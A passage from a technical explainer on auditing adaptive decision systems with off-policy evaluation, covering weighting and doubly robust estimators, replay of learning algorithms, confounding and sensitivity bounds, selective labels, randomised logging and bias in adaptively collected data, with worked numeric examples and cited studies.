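Here aᵢ is the logged action. The faulty model predicted 80 successes in the 200 action 2 records, but there were 100. The 20 extra successes, each with a weight of 5, add 20 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.10 and bring the estimate back to 0.50. A good model can also correct for bad propensities. If the log wrongly records action 2's propensity as 0.25, the weights fall to 4 and plain weighting gives 0.40. But a model that correctly predicts 0.50 leaves no error to correct, so the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.50.

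With both faults, the result is 0.40 + 20 × 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.48, so the method fully protects against either mistake alone but not against both together. Extreme weights also remain a problem. Zhu (2026) points out in *From Weighting to Modeling* that the method reduces the noise by predicting outcomes but does not make the weights themselves more stable. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that the method's accuracy still depends on the effective sample size.

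### Ten decisions in a row

Weighting becomes much harder when an outcome depends on a series of decisions, as a patient's survival may. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. "Always action 2" matches each logged choice with probability 0.2, so it matches ten in a row with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about once in 9.8 million sequences. Each matching sequence then has a weight of about 9.8 million. A log of a million sequences would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no match. A rule that always takes action 1 would match about one sequence in nine, so the difficulty depends on both the length of the sequence and how far the target rule departs from the logging rule.

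When outcomes arrive during the sequence of decisions, the auditor can weight each one by only the choices that came before it. The first outcome then needs one factor, the second needs two, and so on. In HeartSteps, where a step count follows every choice, an auditor could weight each decision separately. That would estimate the effect of changing one prompt after a history that the old rule produced, but it would leave out how a new rule changes the number of prompts people have recently received.

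Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how badly these methods can fail in medicine. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors had chosen among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure, and a patient's history could contain up to 20 such decisions. The researchers scored only whether the patient survived (+100) or died (−100).

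Estimates from unnormalised weighting varied by many orders of magnitude more than the 200-point range of possible scores. Outcome modelling was much steadier but implausibly optimistic. It scored a learned treatment rule at about 70, although the researchers calculated that a score of 50 already meant nobody died. The doctors' treatment scored about 30. A normalised doubly robust estimate appeared to put the learned rule ahead of the doctors, but that lead disappeared with normalised weights and no model. The estimates could not even clearly separate the learned rule from random treatment or no treatment.

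Such a learned rule can also be dangerous. In the same data, learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher even though doctors had hardly ever tried it. The log therefore contained the least evidence about the recommendation that most needed checking. The same limit applies to the AI Clinician, another system for recommending sepsis treatment. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), its developers' reply to critics, agrees that an auditor can infer little from the parts of a patient's history where the system and the doctors would have acted differently.

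### Replaying a system that learns

The calculations so far apply to a fixed target rule. An auditor may instead want to know how a different learning algorithm would have performed over the whole period. The replay then has to supply the outcomes that the algorithm learns from.

Matching replay can estimate how a different decision rule would have performed, even if that rule learns as it goes. The learner chooses an action for each logged situation. If its choice matches the logged action, it sees the outcome and updates itself. Otherwise, the auditor skips the record without updating the learner. The replay thus re-collects the learner's data, taking the outcomes from the log. Li and colleagues proved that when the logging rule chooses uniformly at random and the situations are independent, any history of a given length is as likely in the replay as it would be live.

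They also compared replay with live results for three learning algorithms at Yahoo. One picked the most popular story overall, another the most popular story within the reader's age and gender group, and the third made a separate prediction for each reader. Editors' rules sometimes forced stories onto the page without this being logged, so the replayed and live click rates could differ. The researchers therefore divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live rate and checked whether this ratio was the same for different algorithms on the same day. A line fitted to 16 days of ratios for the two popularity methods had a slope of 1.019, where 1 would be ideal. For overall popularity and individual prediction, 18 days of data gave a slope of 1.113. Replay compared the algorithms quite well, but a lead of a few per cent in replay may not appear in live results.

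One replay of a learner may not be enough to estimate its average performance. Li and colleagues imagine an algorithm that chooses between two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. It chooses based on its first observation and never switches. It succeeds half the time on average, but each run scores either 0 or 1, no matter how long the log is. An auditor can detect this variation only by repeating the replay with different records.

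Matching also shortens the learner's history, an effect that Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) call time acceleration in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*. With K equally likely actions, a log of T records gives the learner only about T/K records to learn from. If there are 20 news stories, a story that was available for 20 hours gives the replayed learner only about an hour's worth of clicks. This only adds noise to the estimate for a fixed rule, but it means a learner is judged over a shorter period of learning, which favours algorithms that learn quickly over those that do better in the end.

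Nicol and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with ten stories and 20,000 visits. One algorithm ignored differences between readers and learned quickly. Another accounted for them, so it learned more slowly but performed better in the long run. A matching replay covered only about 2,000 steps, so its results were misleading about how the algorithms would compare after 20,000. The researchers think the same effect probably explains why a simple algorithm won a public contest that used matching replay on Yahoo data.

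A longer log doesn't necessarily help, because by the time more records arrive, the old stories have gone and the learner has to start again with new ones. Nicol and colleagues instead draw records from the log at random, allowing repeats, until they have K times as many as before. A matching replay of this enlarged log gives the learner about T updates. They repeat this many times and average the results, slightly altering the description of each reader so that the learner can't memorise repeated records. In their tests, this method was more accurate than ordinary matching replay. However, it assumes that nothing important changes during the period the records come from, and their proof covers fixed rules, not algorithms that are still learning.

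### How well estimates agree with live trials

A full test of these methods needs both logged propensities and the true performance of the target rule, and *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that public datasets with both are scarce. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulations. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (October 2026) still describes fully or partly artificial data as the standard way to check estimates against a known answer.

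Companies can make the comparison with their own live trials. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) did so at Netflix in *Beyond Raw Engagement*. Netflix's homepage consists of rows of titles, and the curators want to know how much viewing each row adds. Counting a row's views does not measure this, because the recommender would show something else if the row were removed. The system had logged the probabilities of its random choices, and the researchers used these choices and self-normalised weights to estimate the loss from removing a row. They kept propensities between 0.0001 and 0.9999 and required at least 100 observations for each row.

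They compared these estimates with the results of 11 live trials in which Netflix had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the measured effects (an R² of 0.8212). That is strong agreement for a method that needs no new trial, but 11 trials are too few to estimate the figure precisely. If it is an ordinary squared correlation, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 45 to 95 per cent. The team also tried several estimators before choosing this one, so new trials would be a stronger test. An R² of this kind shows only whether larger estimates go with larger effects, so it could be high even if every estimate were double the measured effect.

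*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) uses the same mathematics to improve live trials. Two versions of a system often make the same choice. When they do, the outcome gives no evidence about which version is better, but its random variation still adds noise to the usual comparison of averages. Jeunen treats the trial as a log from a single logging rule, which picks a version at random and then makes that version's choice. Each record's weight is the difference between the two versions' probabilities of making the logged choice, divided by that choice's overall propensity. Records on which the versions fully agree therefore have a weight of zero.

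The same calculation works on an ordinary log. To compare the even mix with the original rule in the 1,000-decision example, the auditor weights each action 1 record by (0.5 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = −0.375 and each action 2 record by (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. The estimated improvement is (100 × 1.5 − 240 × 0.375) ÷ 1,000 = 0.06, which is the difference between 0.40 for the even mix and 0.34 for the original rule.

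Jeunen proved that in a live trial this approach is never noisier than comparing averages, provided a suitable baseline is subtracted from the outcomes. It is less noisy whenever the two versions sometimes make the same choice and the outcomes of those choices vary. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also uses the similarity between versions to make trials more efficient, but still treats live trials as the best evidence for comparing systems.

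### Choosing an estimator

No estimator is best in every setting. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small artificial graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. They ran each target rule 10,000 times to find its true value, then counted how often each estimator's error came within 10 per cent of the best one's.

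The most successful method, a hybrid that switches between weighting and outcome modelling partway through a sequence, came near the top in only 30 per cent of conditions. The best outcome-modelling method did so in 23.7 per cent, and the best method that used weights alone in 4.7 per cent. Every method did worse with long sequences and with large differences between the rules. Long sequences affected weighting most, while outcome modelling outperformed weighting when the rules differed greatly and data were scarce. Normalised weights were usually more accurate than plain ones, despite their bias. When the researchers had to guess the propensities and guessed badly, both weighting and the hybrids did worse than simple outcome models.

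Fu and colleagues' DOPE benchmark (2021) gave researchers a shared set of tasks and target rules. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it separately measures how well a method selects good rules, using the gap between the best rule available and the best of the few rules that the method ranks highest. A method can get every score wrong by the same amount and still do well on this measure. That may be enough for a company choosing between candidates, but an auditor who has to say whether a system met a fixed standard needs an accurate score.

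Benchmark results also depend on which decision rules the designers include. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that DOPE took its target rules from different stages of training a single algorithm. The 2023 paper's own tests used two algorithms with several settings and added different amounts of randomness to their choices. The estimator that does best on a benchmark may not be the best one for a particular log. It is safer to run several estimators with different weaknesses and to treat a large disagreement between them as a finding about the log.

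### When a few records decide the answer

Even when the estimators agree, the result may depend on a few records. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues measure this in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) by removing one record and recalculating the estimate. A record's influence is the resulting change as a share of the original estimate. In the 1,000-decision example, removing one successful action 2 record lowers the plain weighted estimate for "always action 2" by (5 − 0.50) ÷ 999 = 0.0045. That is less than 1 per cent of 0.50, so no single record changes the estimate much.

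The researchers applied the idea to intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Their records consisted of *transitions*, each giving a patient's condition, the treatment and the condition that followed. The target rule gave the treatment that was most common among the 50 most similar cases. Of 6,863 transitions, six had an influence above 5 per cent, and one of these, a sharp fall in blood pressure that nobody had treated, had an influence of 29 per cent.

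An intensive-care doctor saw from the surrounding records that the patient had been alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. When the researchers replaced the low reading with the patient's previous normal one, the transition no longer stood out. In another of the six, treatment seemed to come too late after a patient suddenly got worse. The doctor attributed this to a wrong timestamp, and moving the treatment one step earlier removed that problem too.

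An influential transition isn't always an error. In a cancer simulation, the method flagged several transitions in a dataset where the estimate was only 8 per cent off, and those transitions showed typical responses to treatment. In another dataset, the flagged transitions were extreme outliers and the estimate was 23 per cent off. Sometimes an influential transition leads to a condition in which no similar patient in the log received the treatment the target rule would give next. The rule's performance then can't be estimated from the log, even with expert review.

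Influence also depends on the estimator. When the researchers applied three kinds of weighting to the same simulated patients, the set of five most influential histories was different for each. An auditor should therefore repeat the check for every estimator in the report. If the check finds no influential record, that rules out dependence on any single record. But a group of similar records may share the same fault, and removing them one at a time can miss it.

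### What would have happened to one person

All of these methods estimate averages. People affected by a decision often want to know about their own case. An auditor who has the stored rule and a person's logged inputs can run the rule to see exactly what it would have decided, or the probability of each possible decision, but the log does not show how that decision would have turned out.

Suppose action 1 succeeds for 30 per cent of people and action 2 for 50 per cent, and the system took action 1 for a particular person and it failed. The chance that action 2 would have worked for this person may differ from 50 per cent, because the failure of action 1 may be informative. The chance is lowest if everyone who would succeed with action 1 would also succeed with action 2. In that case, 20 per cent of the population would succeed only with action 2, and since action 1 fails for 70 per cent,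 the chance is 20 ÷ 70, or 29 per cent. The chance is highest if nobody would succeed with both actions, which makes it 50 ÷ 70, or 71 per cent.

The log would be the same at both extremes and at every point between them, so collecting more records of the same kind would never narrow the range. Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how one person's possible outcomes are related.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) assumes that each possible outcome has a score, the sum of a term reflecting its probability and a random value, and that the outcome with the highest score occurs. The auditor works out which random values could have produced the observed outcome, keeps those values, changes the action and sees which outcome now has the highest score. The result can therefore switch to a different outcome only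 if the new action makes that outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, this means that anyone who succeeds with action 1 would also succeed with action 2, so the model gives 29 per cent, the bottom of the range. The assumption may be reasonable if action 2 is a stronger version of action 1, but it would be a poor one for two drugs that help different kinds of patient. The auditor cannot tell from the log alone which case applies. Oberst and Sontag used their model to find patients whose predicted course under a new rule differed most from what had happened. Doctors can then examine those cases and judge whether the prediction is believable.

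## Correcting for the system's own past choices

An adaptive system's past choices can distort an audit in four ways. The system may have given one action mostly to people who would have done well anyway. It may never have made the choice the auditor wants to evaluate. It may have dropped an option after a few unlucky results. And its past choices may have changed the people whose behaviour it now records. Correcting for one problem may not fix the others.

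### When the reason for a choice also affects the outcome

Suppose a system has handled 1,000 people, half of them low-risk and half high-risk. Low-risk people succeed 80 per cent of the time and high-risk people 40 per cent, whichever action they receive. The system gives action 2 to 90 per cent of the low-risk group and 10 per cent of the high-risk group.

| Group | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
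| Low-risk | 40 successes among 50 people | 360 successes among 450 people |
| High-risk | 180 successes among 450 people | 20 successes among 50 people |
| Everyone | 220 successes among 500 people (0.44) | 380 successes among 500 people (0.76) |

Action 2 appears to raise the success rate by 32 percentage points, although it has no effect. Dividing each success by the propensity of the choice removes the confounding. For action 2, this gives 360 ÷ 0.9 + 20 ÷ 0.1 = 600 successes per 1,000 people, a rate of 0.60. For action 1, it gives 40 ÷ 0.1 + 180 ÷ 0.9 = 600, also a rate of 0.60.

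The calculation uses the propensity, not the risk itself, so the answer would still be 0.60 if the log had stored 0.9 or 0.1 beside each choice and left out the risk group. When no propensities were stored, as when a doctor or loan officer made the decisions, the auditor has to estimate them from people's recorded characteristics. This works only if the record includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

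An auditor can look for confounding by comparing the people who received each action. After correct weighting, the people who received action 2 should resemble everyone in the log. In the example, low-risk people make up 90 per cent of this group before weighting and 50 per cent afterwards. If a recorded characteristic remains clearly unbalanced, the propensities are probably wrong or records are missing. But good balance on age and income doesn't show that unrecorded characteristics are balanced too.

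### When nobody recorded the reason

Suppose the log contains neither the risk group nor the propensities. Each action went to half of the people, so the auditor assumes a propensity of 0.5 for everyone and gets the misleading figures of 0.76 and 0.44. *Sensitivity bounds* show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn that result.

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, work with a standard model in which the auditor sets a limit, Λ, on how far the hidden factor could multiply or divide the odds of receiving an action. (The odds are the probability of the action divided by the probability of not receiving it.) If e is the propensity that the auditor estimates from the record and e₀ the true one, then:

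1/Λ ≤ [e₀ ÷ (1 − e₀)] ÷ [e ÷ (1 − e)] ≤ Λ

A limit of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. With an estimated propensity of 0.5, a limit of 7/3 allows true propensities between 0.3 and 0.7. The auditor considers every set of propensities that stays within the limit and fits the log, then reports the lowest and highest success rates they produce.

In the example, the ranges for the two actions first meet at 0.60, when the limit reaches 7/3. A hidden factor of this strength could produce the log even if the action had no effect. Suppose 600 people would succeed and 400 would fail whatever the system did. If the system gave action 2 to 380 of the first group and 120 of the second, the log would show the same success rates of 0.76 and 0.44. The propensities for action 2 would be 0.63 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, both within the limit.

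The actual hidden factor is much stronger, since it moves the odds from 1 to 9 or to 1/9. With a limit of 9, action 2's success rate could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.87, and action 1's from 0.24 to 0.69. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the log which action is better.

The method used to calculate the bounds also affects how robust the finding looks. The weighted records have to add up to the 1,000 people in the log, which rules out some sets of propensities. An earlier method ignores such constraints, so its two ranges would already meet at a limit of about 2.0, making the finding look more fragile than it is. Dorn and Guo's bounds are the narrowest possible in large samples if the auditor models the outcomes well. If the model is poor, the bounds are too wide rather than too narrow. The statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, such as spending, and Dorn and Guo only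 conjecture that the method could be adapted for outcomes like success and failure.

An auditor cannot work out the right limit from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' judgement but also describes a way to calibrate the limit. In a job-training study, eligibility was assigned at random, which gave a separate set of bounds for comparison. An auditor without such an experiment can leave out a recorded factor, such as income, and see how far the estimated odds move. If the range is still too wide to support a conclusion, the system has to start recording the missing factor or making some choices at random.

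Hidden factors bias the estimate more when an outcome depends on a series of decisions. Suppose the auditor believes that each logged choice had a propensity of 0.5 when the true figure was 0.4. The weight for one decision is then too small by a factor of 1.25, and the weight for ten decisions by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions if a hidden factor affects all of them.

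Researchers have argued that in many settings, unrecorded information mainly affects one decision. When a patient with sepsis arrives at a hospital, for example, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay antibiotics and also make death more likely, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. The researchers simulated sepsis and autism treatment to compare this case with one where unrecorded information confounds every decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when only one decision was confounded, the comparisons between treatment rules held up to a confounding limit above 5. When every decision was confounded, the bounds stopped being informative at about 1.5. An auditor therefore needs to ask the staff which decisions relied on unrecorded information, because this may matter more than the size of the log.

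### Choices the system never made

A deterministic rule always makes the same choice in the same situation, so its log, however long, contains no outcomes for any other choice in that situation.

Researchers call one form of this problem *selective labels*. It arises in lending and bail, where the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. The lender never learns whether the 400 it rejected would have repaid. Likewise, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

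The lender can use its log to evaluate a stricter rule, since such a rule would approve only people whose outcomes the lender knows. But if a more lenient rule would approve the same 600 applicants and 100 of those refused, the lender can tell only that the repayment rate would be between 77 per cent (540 ÷ 700), if none of the 100 repaid, and 91 per cent (640 ÷ 700), if all of them did.

A model trained on the approved applicants can fill the gap, but it may underestimate the risk of lending to those who were refused. Loan officers may have refused people for reasons that the record omits, such as evasive answers in an interview, so refused applicants may be worse risks than approved ones who look identical on paper. If applications reach officers at random, differences between officers can help, because a lenient officer's extra approvals supply outcomes for some of the people whom a strict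 one would refuse. Outcomes are still missing for applicants whom every officer would refuse.

The clearest sign of missing overlap is a logged propensity of exactly 0 or 1 where the target rule would sometimes choose differently. The importance weights should average about 1, so an average of 0.7 in a large log suggests that about 30 per cent of the target rule's behaviour has no support in the data.

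Missing overlap is common in systems that rank products or videos. Six items can appear in 720 different orders, and operators often consider random ordering inefficient and risky. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old system always shows three items in the same order, while the new rule would show that order only 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary weighting gives every record a weight of 0.1. This in effect counts the other 90 per cent of the new rule's behaviour as earning nothing, so the estimate is far too low.

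Tanaka and colleagues get around this by using the randomness in people's clicks. Someone who sees three items might click any of them, even if the order never changes. In their example, item 3 has a 0.2 chance of a click under the old system and 0.48 under the new rule, so any outcome that follows a click on item 3, such as a purchase, gets a weight of 0.48 ÷ 0.2 = 2.4.

The method requires that every item people might click under the new rule had some chance of being clicked under the old one. It also requires that what happens after a click does not depend on the other items in the list. In simulations, violating this second requirement increased the error only slightly.

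The first condition was a bigger problem in a test based on KuaiRec, a set of records from a Chinese video app. The old system chose 6 of 10 videos for each person and never showed the other 4, so the estimates were still biased, though less than those of older methods. The test also used simulated clicks. In a real audit, the click probabilities have to come from a model trained on the deterministic log, and that model has to predict how people would respond to orders that nobody has seen. The method replaces an impossible calculation with an assumption about click behaviour, and a short live test with reordered lists would be a good way to check it.

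### Randomising on purpose

The more reliable remedy is to make some choices at random before anyone needs the data. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study how to set the probabilities for these choices in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. In one simulation, a recommender had 10,000 items, and the rule being evaluated chose among the 10 best with equal probability. One log recorded uniformly random choices from all the items, and another recorded random choices from the 10 that a rough prediction ranked highest. A thousand records from the second log gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 from the first.

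Uniform choice is the safest design only for someone who knows nothing about either the target rule or the likely outcomes. If the designer knows both, and the outcome is success or failure, plain importance weighting is most accurate when the logging probability of each action is proportional to:

target rule's probability × √(success rate)

Suppose item A succeeds 90 per cent of the time and item B 10 per cent. The log should contain A with probability 0.25 if the target rule would choose A 10 per cent of the time, and with probability of about 0.96 if it would choose A 90 per cent of the time. If the target rule always makes the same choice, the best design is to run that rule.

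An auditor rarely knows years ahead which rule someone will question, and a log designed to test one rule may be useless for testing another. In the simulation with 10,000 items, the efficient log contained almost nothing about 9,990 of them. Leaving out unpromising choices can reduce the average error of estimates from a small log, but the bias this introduces doesn't shrink as the log grows. For audits, it is therefore better to give every defensible choice a minimum probability, as the designers of HeartSteps did, and to concentrate the remaining probability where questions are most likely.

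That minimum can reduce the number of successes. Suppose the system has already learned that action 2 succeeds 50 per cent of the time and action 1 only 30 per cent. Giving action 1 to 10 per cent of people then means two fewer successes per 100 decisions. Lowering the share to 1 per cent reduces the loss to one success per 500 decisions, but a log of 1,000 decisions would then contain only about 10 records of action 1.

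The people harmed by randomised decisions may not be the ones who benefit from the audit. A dull film recommendation does little harm, so a streaming service can reasonably randomise without asking each viewer. Jailing defendants at random to get better data would be indefensible. Releasing a few defendants whom a judge would narrowly have detained is easier to justify to them, but it may put other people at risk. Approving a few loan applicants just below the cut-off gives them something they wanted, but those who default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Randomising is easiest to defend close to the cut-off, where nobody knows which decision is better. Randomising only there produces a log that supports conclusions about modest changes to the rule, but not about radically different rules.

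### Averages that come out too low

Averages computed from a log can be wrong even when there are no hidden factors, if the system gathered its data adaptively. Suppose an option succeeds half the time. The system tries it once, and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded.

- With probability 0.5 the first attempt fails, and the recorded average is 0.
- With probability 0.25 the first succeeds and the second fails, for an average of 0.5.
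- With probability 0.25 both succeed, for an average of 1.

The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although every attempt had a 0.5 chance of success. A failed first attempt ends the trial and stays in the record, while a successful one leads to a second attempt that tends to lower the average. If an auditor could pool the attempts from thousands of such trials, the overall success rate would be about 0.5, because the luckier trials would contribute more attempts. But an audit usually can't do this because it has only one history for each option.

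Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under two conditions. First, if the system would choose an option given its average so far, it would also choose it if that average were higher and everything else were the same. Second, when the system passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, every option's expected average is at or below its true value, and equals it only if the option's own results do not affect how often the system tries it. With two options, the first condition is enough. Many standard learning algorithms meet both conditions.

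The best option's average can be more biased than the others. Nie and colleagues work out a case in which the system tries two options once each and then repeats whichever did better, with ties going to the first. If the true success rates are p and q, the first option's average is too low by ½p(1 − p)q and the second's by ½q(1 − q)(1 − p). Both are too low by 0.0625 when both rates are 0.5, but when the rates are 0.8 and 0.9, the first is too low by 0.072 and the second by only 0.009.

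A long log may not solve the problem. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the bias for UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the averages of options it has seldom tried and picks the highest total. For any option that is not the single best, the ratio of the bias to the standard error, the usual measure of random error in an average, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of decisions. Going from a thousand decisions to a million reduces this ratio by only 29 per cent. Confidence intervals and tests are most distorted when several options tie for best.

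An option's recorded average success rate may be too low if the number of times the system tried it depends heavily on how the first few attempts went. The auditor can estimate this bias by running the learning algorithm many times in a simulation with known success rates and checking how far the recorded averages fall below them.

### Restoring valid intervals

Importance weighting removes this bias if the propensities are known and never zero. Suppose the system tries the option again with probability 0.1 after a failure and 0.9 after a success. The auditor divides any success on the second attempt by the propensity of that attempt, then averages over the two rounds. A single estimate can still be far off. If the first attempt fails and the system tries again and succeeds, the estimate is (0 + 1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5, even though a success rate cannot exceed 1.

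*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that this remains a problem in long experiments. In its example, two options are equally good. The system splits the first half of its trials evenly, then gives 90 per cent of the second half to whichever option looks better. The option that was lucky early gets many more trials, so its weighted estimate is much more precise than the other's. Over many repetitions, an option's estimates are therefore a mixture of precise and erratic ones, and don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

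Their remedy adds a second set of weights that reduces the influence of decisions where the option had a low propensity. If sₜ is the doubly robust estimate from decision t alone and eₜ is the option's propensity at that point, the simplest version is:

estimate = Σ √eₜ × sₜ ÷ Σ √eₜ

The variance of sₜ is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ, so multiplying it by √eₜ makes every decision contribute about the same amount of noise, no matter how the propensities changed. In the two-round example, using plain weighted scores, the extreme estimate falls from 5 to 2.4. The new weights introduce a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

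Hadad and colleagues tested the method in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 decisions. Confidence intervals from ordinary averages missed the true value far too often when the options were equal or nearly equal. Intervals from the adaptive weights contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the system had tried the worst option only about 50 times.

The guarantee requires that the auditor know the propensities, that the propensities not shrink towards zero too quickly, and that the outcomes not drift over time. The auditor also has to fix the end of the period in advance, because stopping when the result looks interesting would invalidate the interval. For a deterministic algorithm such as UCB1, Hadad and colleagues point to another kind of interval that allows any choice rule and any stopping time. This interval is often wide and requires a known limit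 on the outcomes or their variance.

When the choice also depends on a person's characteristics, overlap can improve for some people while it worsens for others. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) simulated a learning system with five treatments and five types of person. They evaluated a rule that always gave the first treatment, which was best for only 60 per cent of people. As the system learned, it gave that treatment to the other 40 per cent less and less often. Outcome modelling underestimated the rule's value, and the doubly robust method gave very erratic estimates.

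Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate the stabilising weights separately for each type of person. Their intervals are valid only if the system's long-run propensities would be much the same each time it ran. A greedy learner can violate this condition if early luck leads it to settle on one of two equally good treatments. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds that the propensities of some popular algorithms, including LinUCB, may never settle if their model of the outcomes is wrong. An auditor can check this condition by restarting the learner in a simulation with different random seeds and comparing the final propensities.

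Published tests of such methods often leave out the figures an auditor needs most. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health studies. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies calculated the chance of detecting a real effect, but only 8 of 35 measured bias and 5 of 12 checked how often interval estimates contained the true value.

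### When past choices change later evidence

A feedback loop can begin with a mistake about timing. *Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference*, a paper from Amazon (Fiez, Gamez and colleagues, 2022), describes a test of two messages on a retailer's web page. The system set each message's chance of being shown equal to the probability, given the data so far, that it was the better one. After eight days it was showing message A to most visitors, and A had the higher overall success rate, even though message B had done better on most days.

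Suppose 1,000 people visit in an ordinary week, and the system splits them evenly between messages A and B. A succeeds with 5 per cent and B with 6 per cent. The next week there is a sale, so the rates rise to 10 and 11 per cent, and the system shows A to 900 of 1,000 visitors. Over both weeks, A has 115 successes in 1,400 views, or 8.2 per cent, and B has 41 in 600, or 6.8 per cent. A appears better because a larger share of its views came during the sale. A system that chooses messages based on these totals will show A even more often, which can make the error worse.

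Comparing the options day by day exposes the problem. Fiez and colleagues correct for it by dividing each day's successes by that day's propensity, which estimates how each message would have done if every visitor had seen it. In the example, this gives 7.5 per cent for A and 8.5 per cent for B. They also recommend showing the remaining options equally often and dropping one only when the evidence against it is strong. However, an option dropped today might have been the best one next month.

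Weighting cannot correct for recommendations that change what people like. Suppose a listener plays half of the jazz and half of the rock that a music service recommends. For a month the service recommends mostly jazz, and familiarity raises the listener's rate for jazz to 60 per cent. An auditor who correctly weights the next month's records will find rates of 60 per cent for jazz and 50 per cent for rock. Those figures describe the listener's present tastes, but they do not show that jazz was the better recommendation at the start, and a month of mostly rock might have raised the rate for rock just as much.

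Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learned from people who had already been following recommendations. The users' behaviour became more alike, but they got no more value from what they chose. In a real log, this growing similarity would look like evidence of shared tastes.

To detect such a loop, an auditor can compare people whose early recommendations differed only by chance. If those who received more jazz later like it more, exposure has changed their tastes. The service can also keep a randomly chosen group on a fixed rule that does not respond to their behaviour. Comparing this group with everyone else over several months shows the combined effect of the learning system, including any change in preferences. The comparison doesn't show what a third rule would have done, and it will understate the effect if people in the fixed group pick up new tastes from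 friends who use the main system.

### A log with good coverage and too little information

To estimate how a new rule would have changed people over time, the auditor has to evaluate whole sequences of choices. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, September 2026) proves that if the logging rule depends on what happened earlier in the sequence, a log may not be good enough for this, even if it contains every action and every kind of situation many times.

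The proof uses a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step an agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in the upper or lower lane. At the end it succeeds with probability 0.25 in one lane and 0.75 in the other. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The target rule always continues, so its success rate is either 0.25 or 0.75, depending on which lane that is.

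The logging rule chooses each of the three actions with equal probability at the first step. After that, it favours continuing until the agent has used a gate, and then favours repeating the last gate used. Every action has a probability of at least one in six at every step, and after the first step the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time, so coverage is excellent by the usual measures.

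But passing through any gate erases the effect of the first step, so only a run, or *episode*, that continues every time contains evidence about the target rule. In a corridor of H stages, the probability of such an episode is ⅓ × (⅔)^(H−2), which is about one in 22,400 for 24 stages. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting the right answer, an auditor needs 43 episodes if the corridor has 4 stages and 143,982 if it has 24. No better method of calculation can reduce these numbers, even for an auditor who knows both possible versions of the corridor in full.

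This finding means that an auditor certifying a log needs to know how many logged sequences preserve the information that determines the target rule's result. Counting how often each action and each hidden condition occurs is not enough. For an app that sends prompts, the auditor might count people who went several weeks with about as few prompts as the target rule would send, rather than single afternoons without a prompt.

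Jajoo built the corridor as a worst case, in which one early event decides everything and almost every later action erases it, so the result does not mean that logs from real systems usually need exponentially many episodes. In many real systems, the effect of an early choice fades or some later measurement reveals it, and an audit can then work with much less data. The logging rule in the corridor never learns from one episode to the next, so the difficulty comes from its memory within an episode, not from retraining.

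Small changes to what the auditor can observe remove the problem. If the log recorded the agent's lane after the first step, four episodes would be enough for the same 90 per cent chance, however long the corridor. If the auditor could run the target rule itself, seven episodes would be enough.

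## Removing data to find what changed the system

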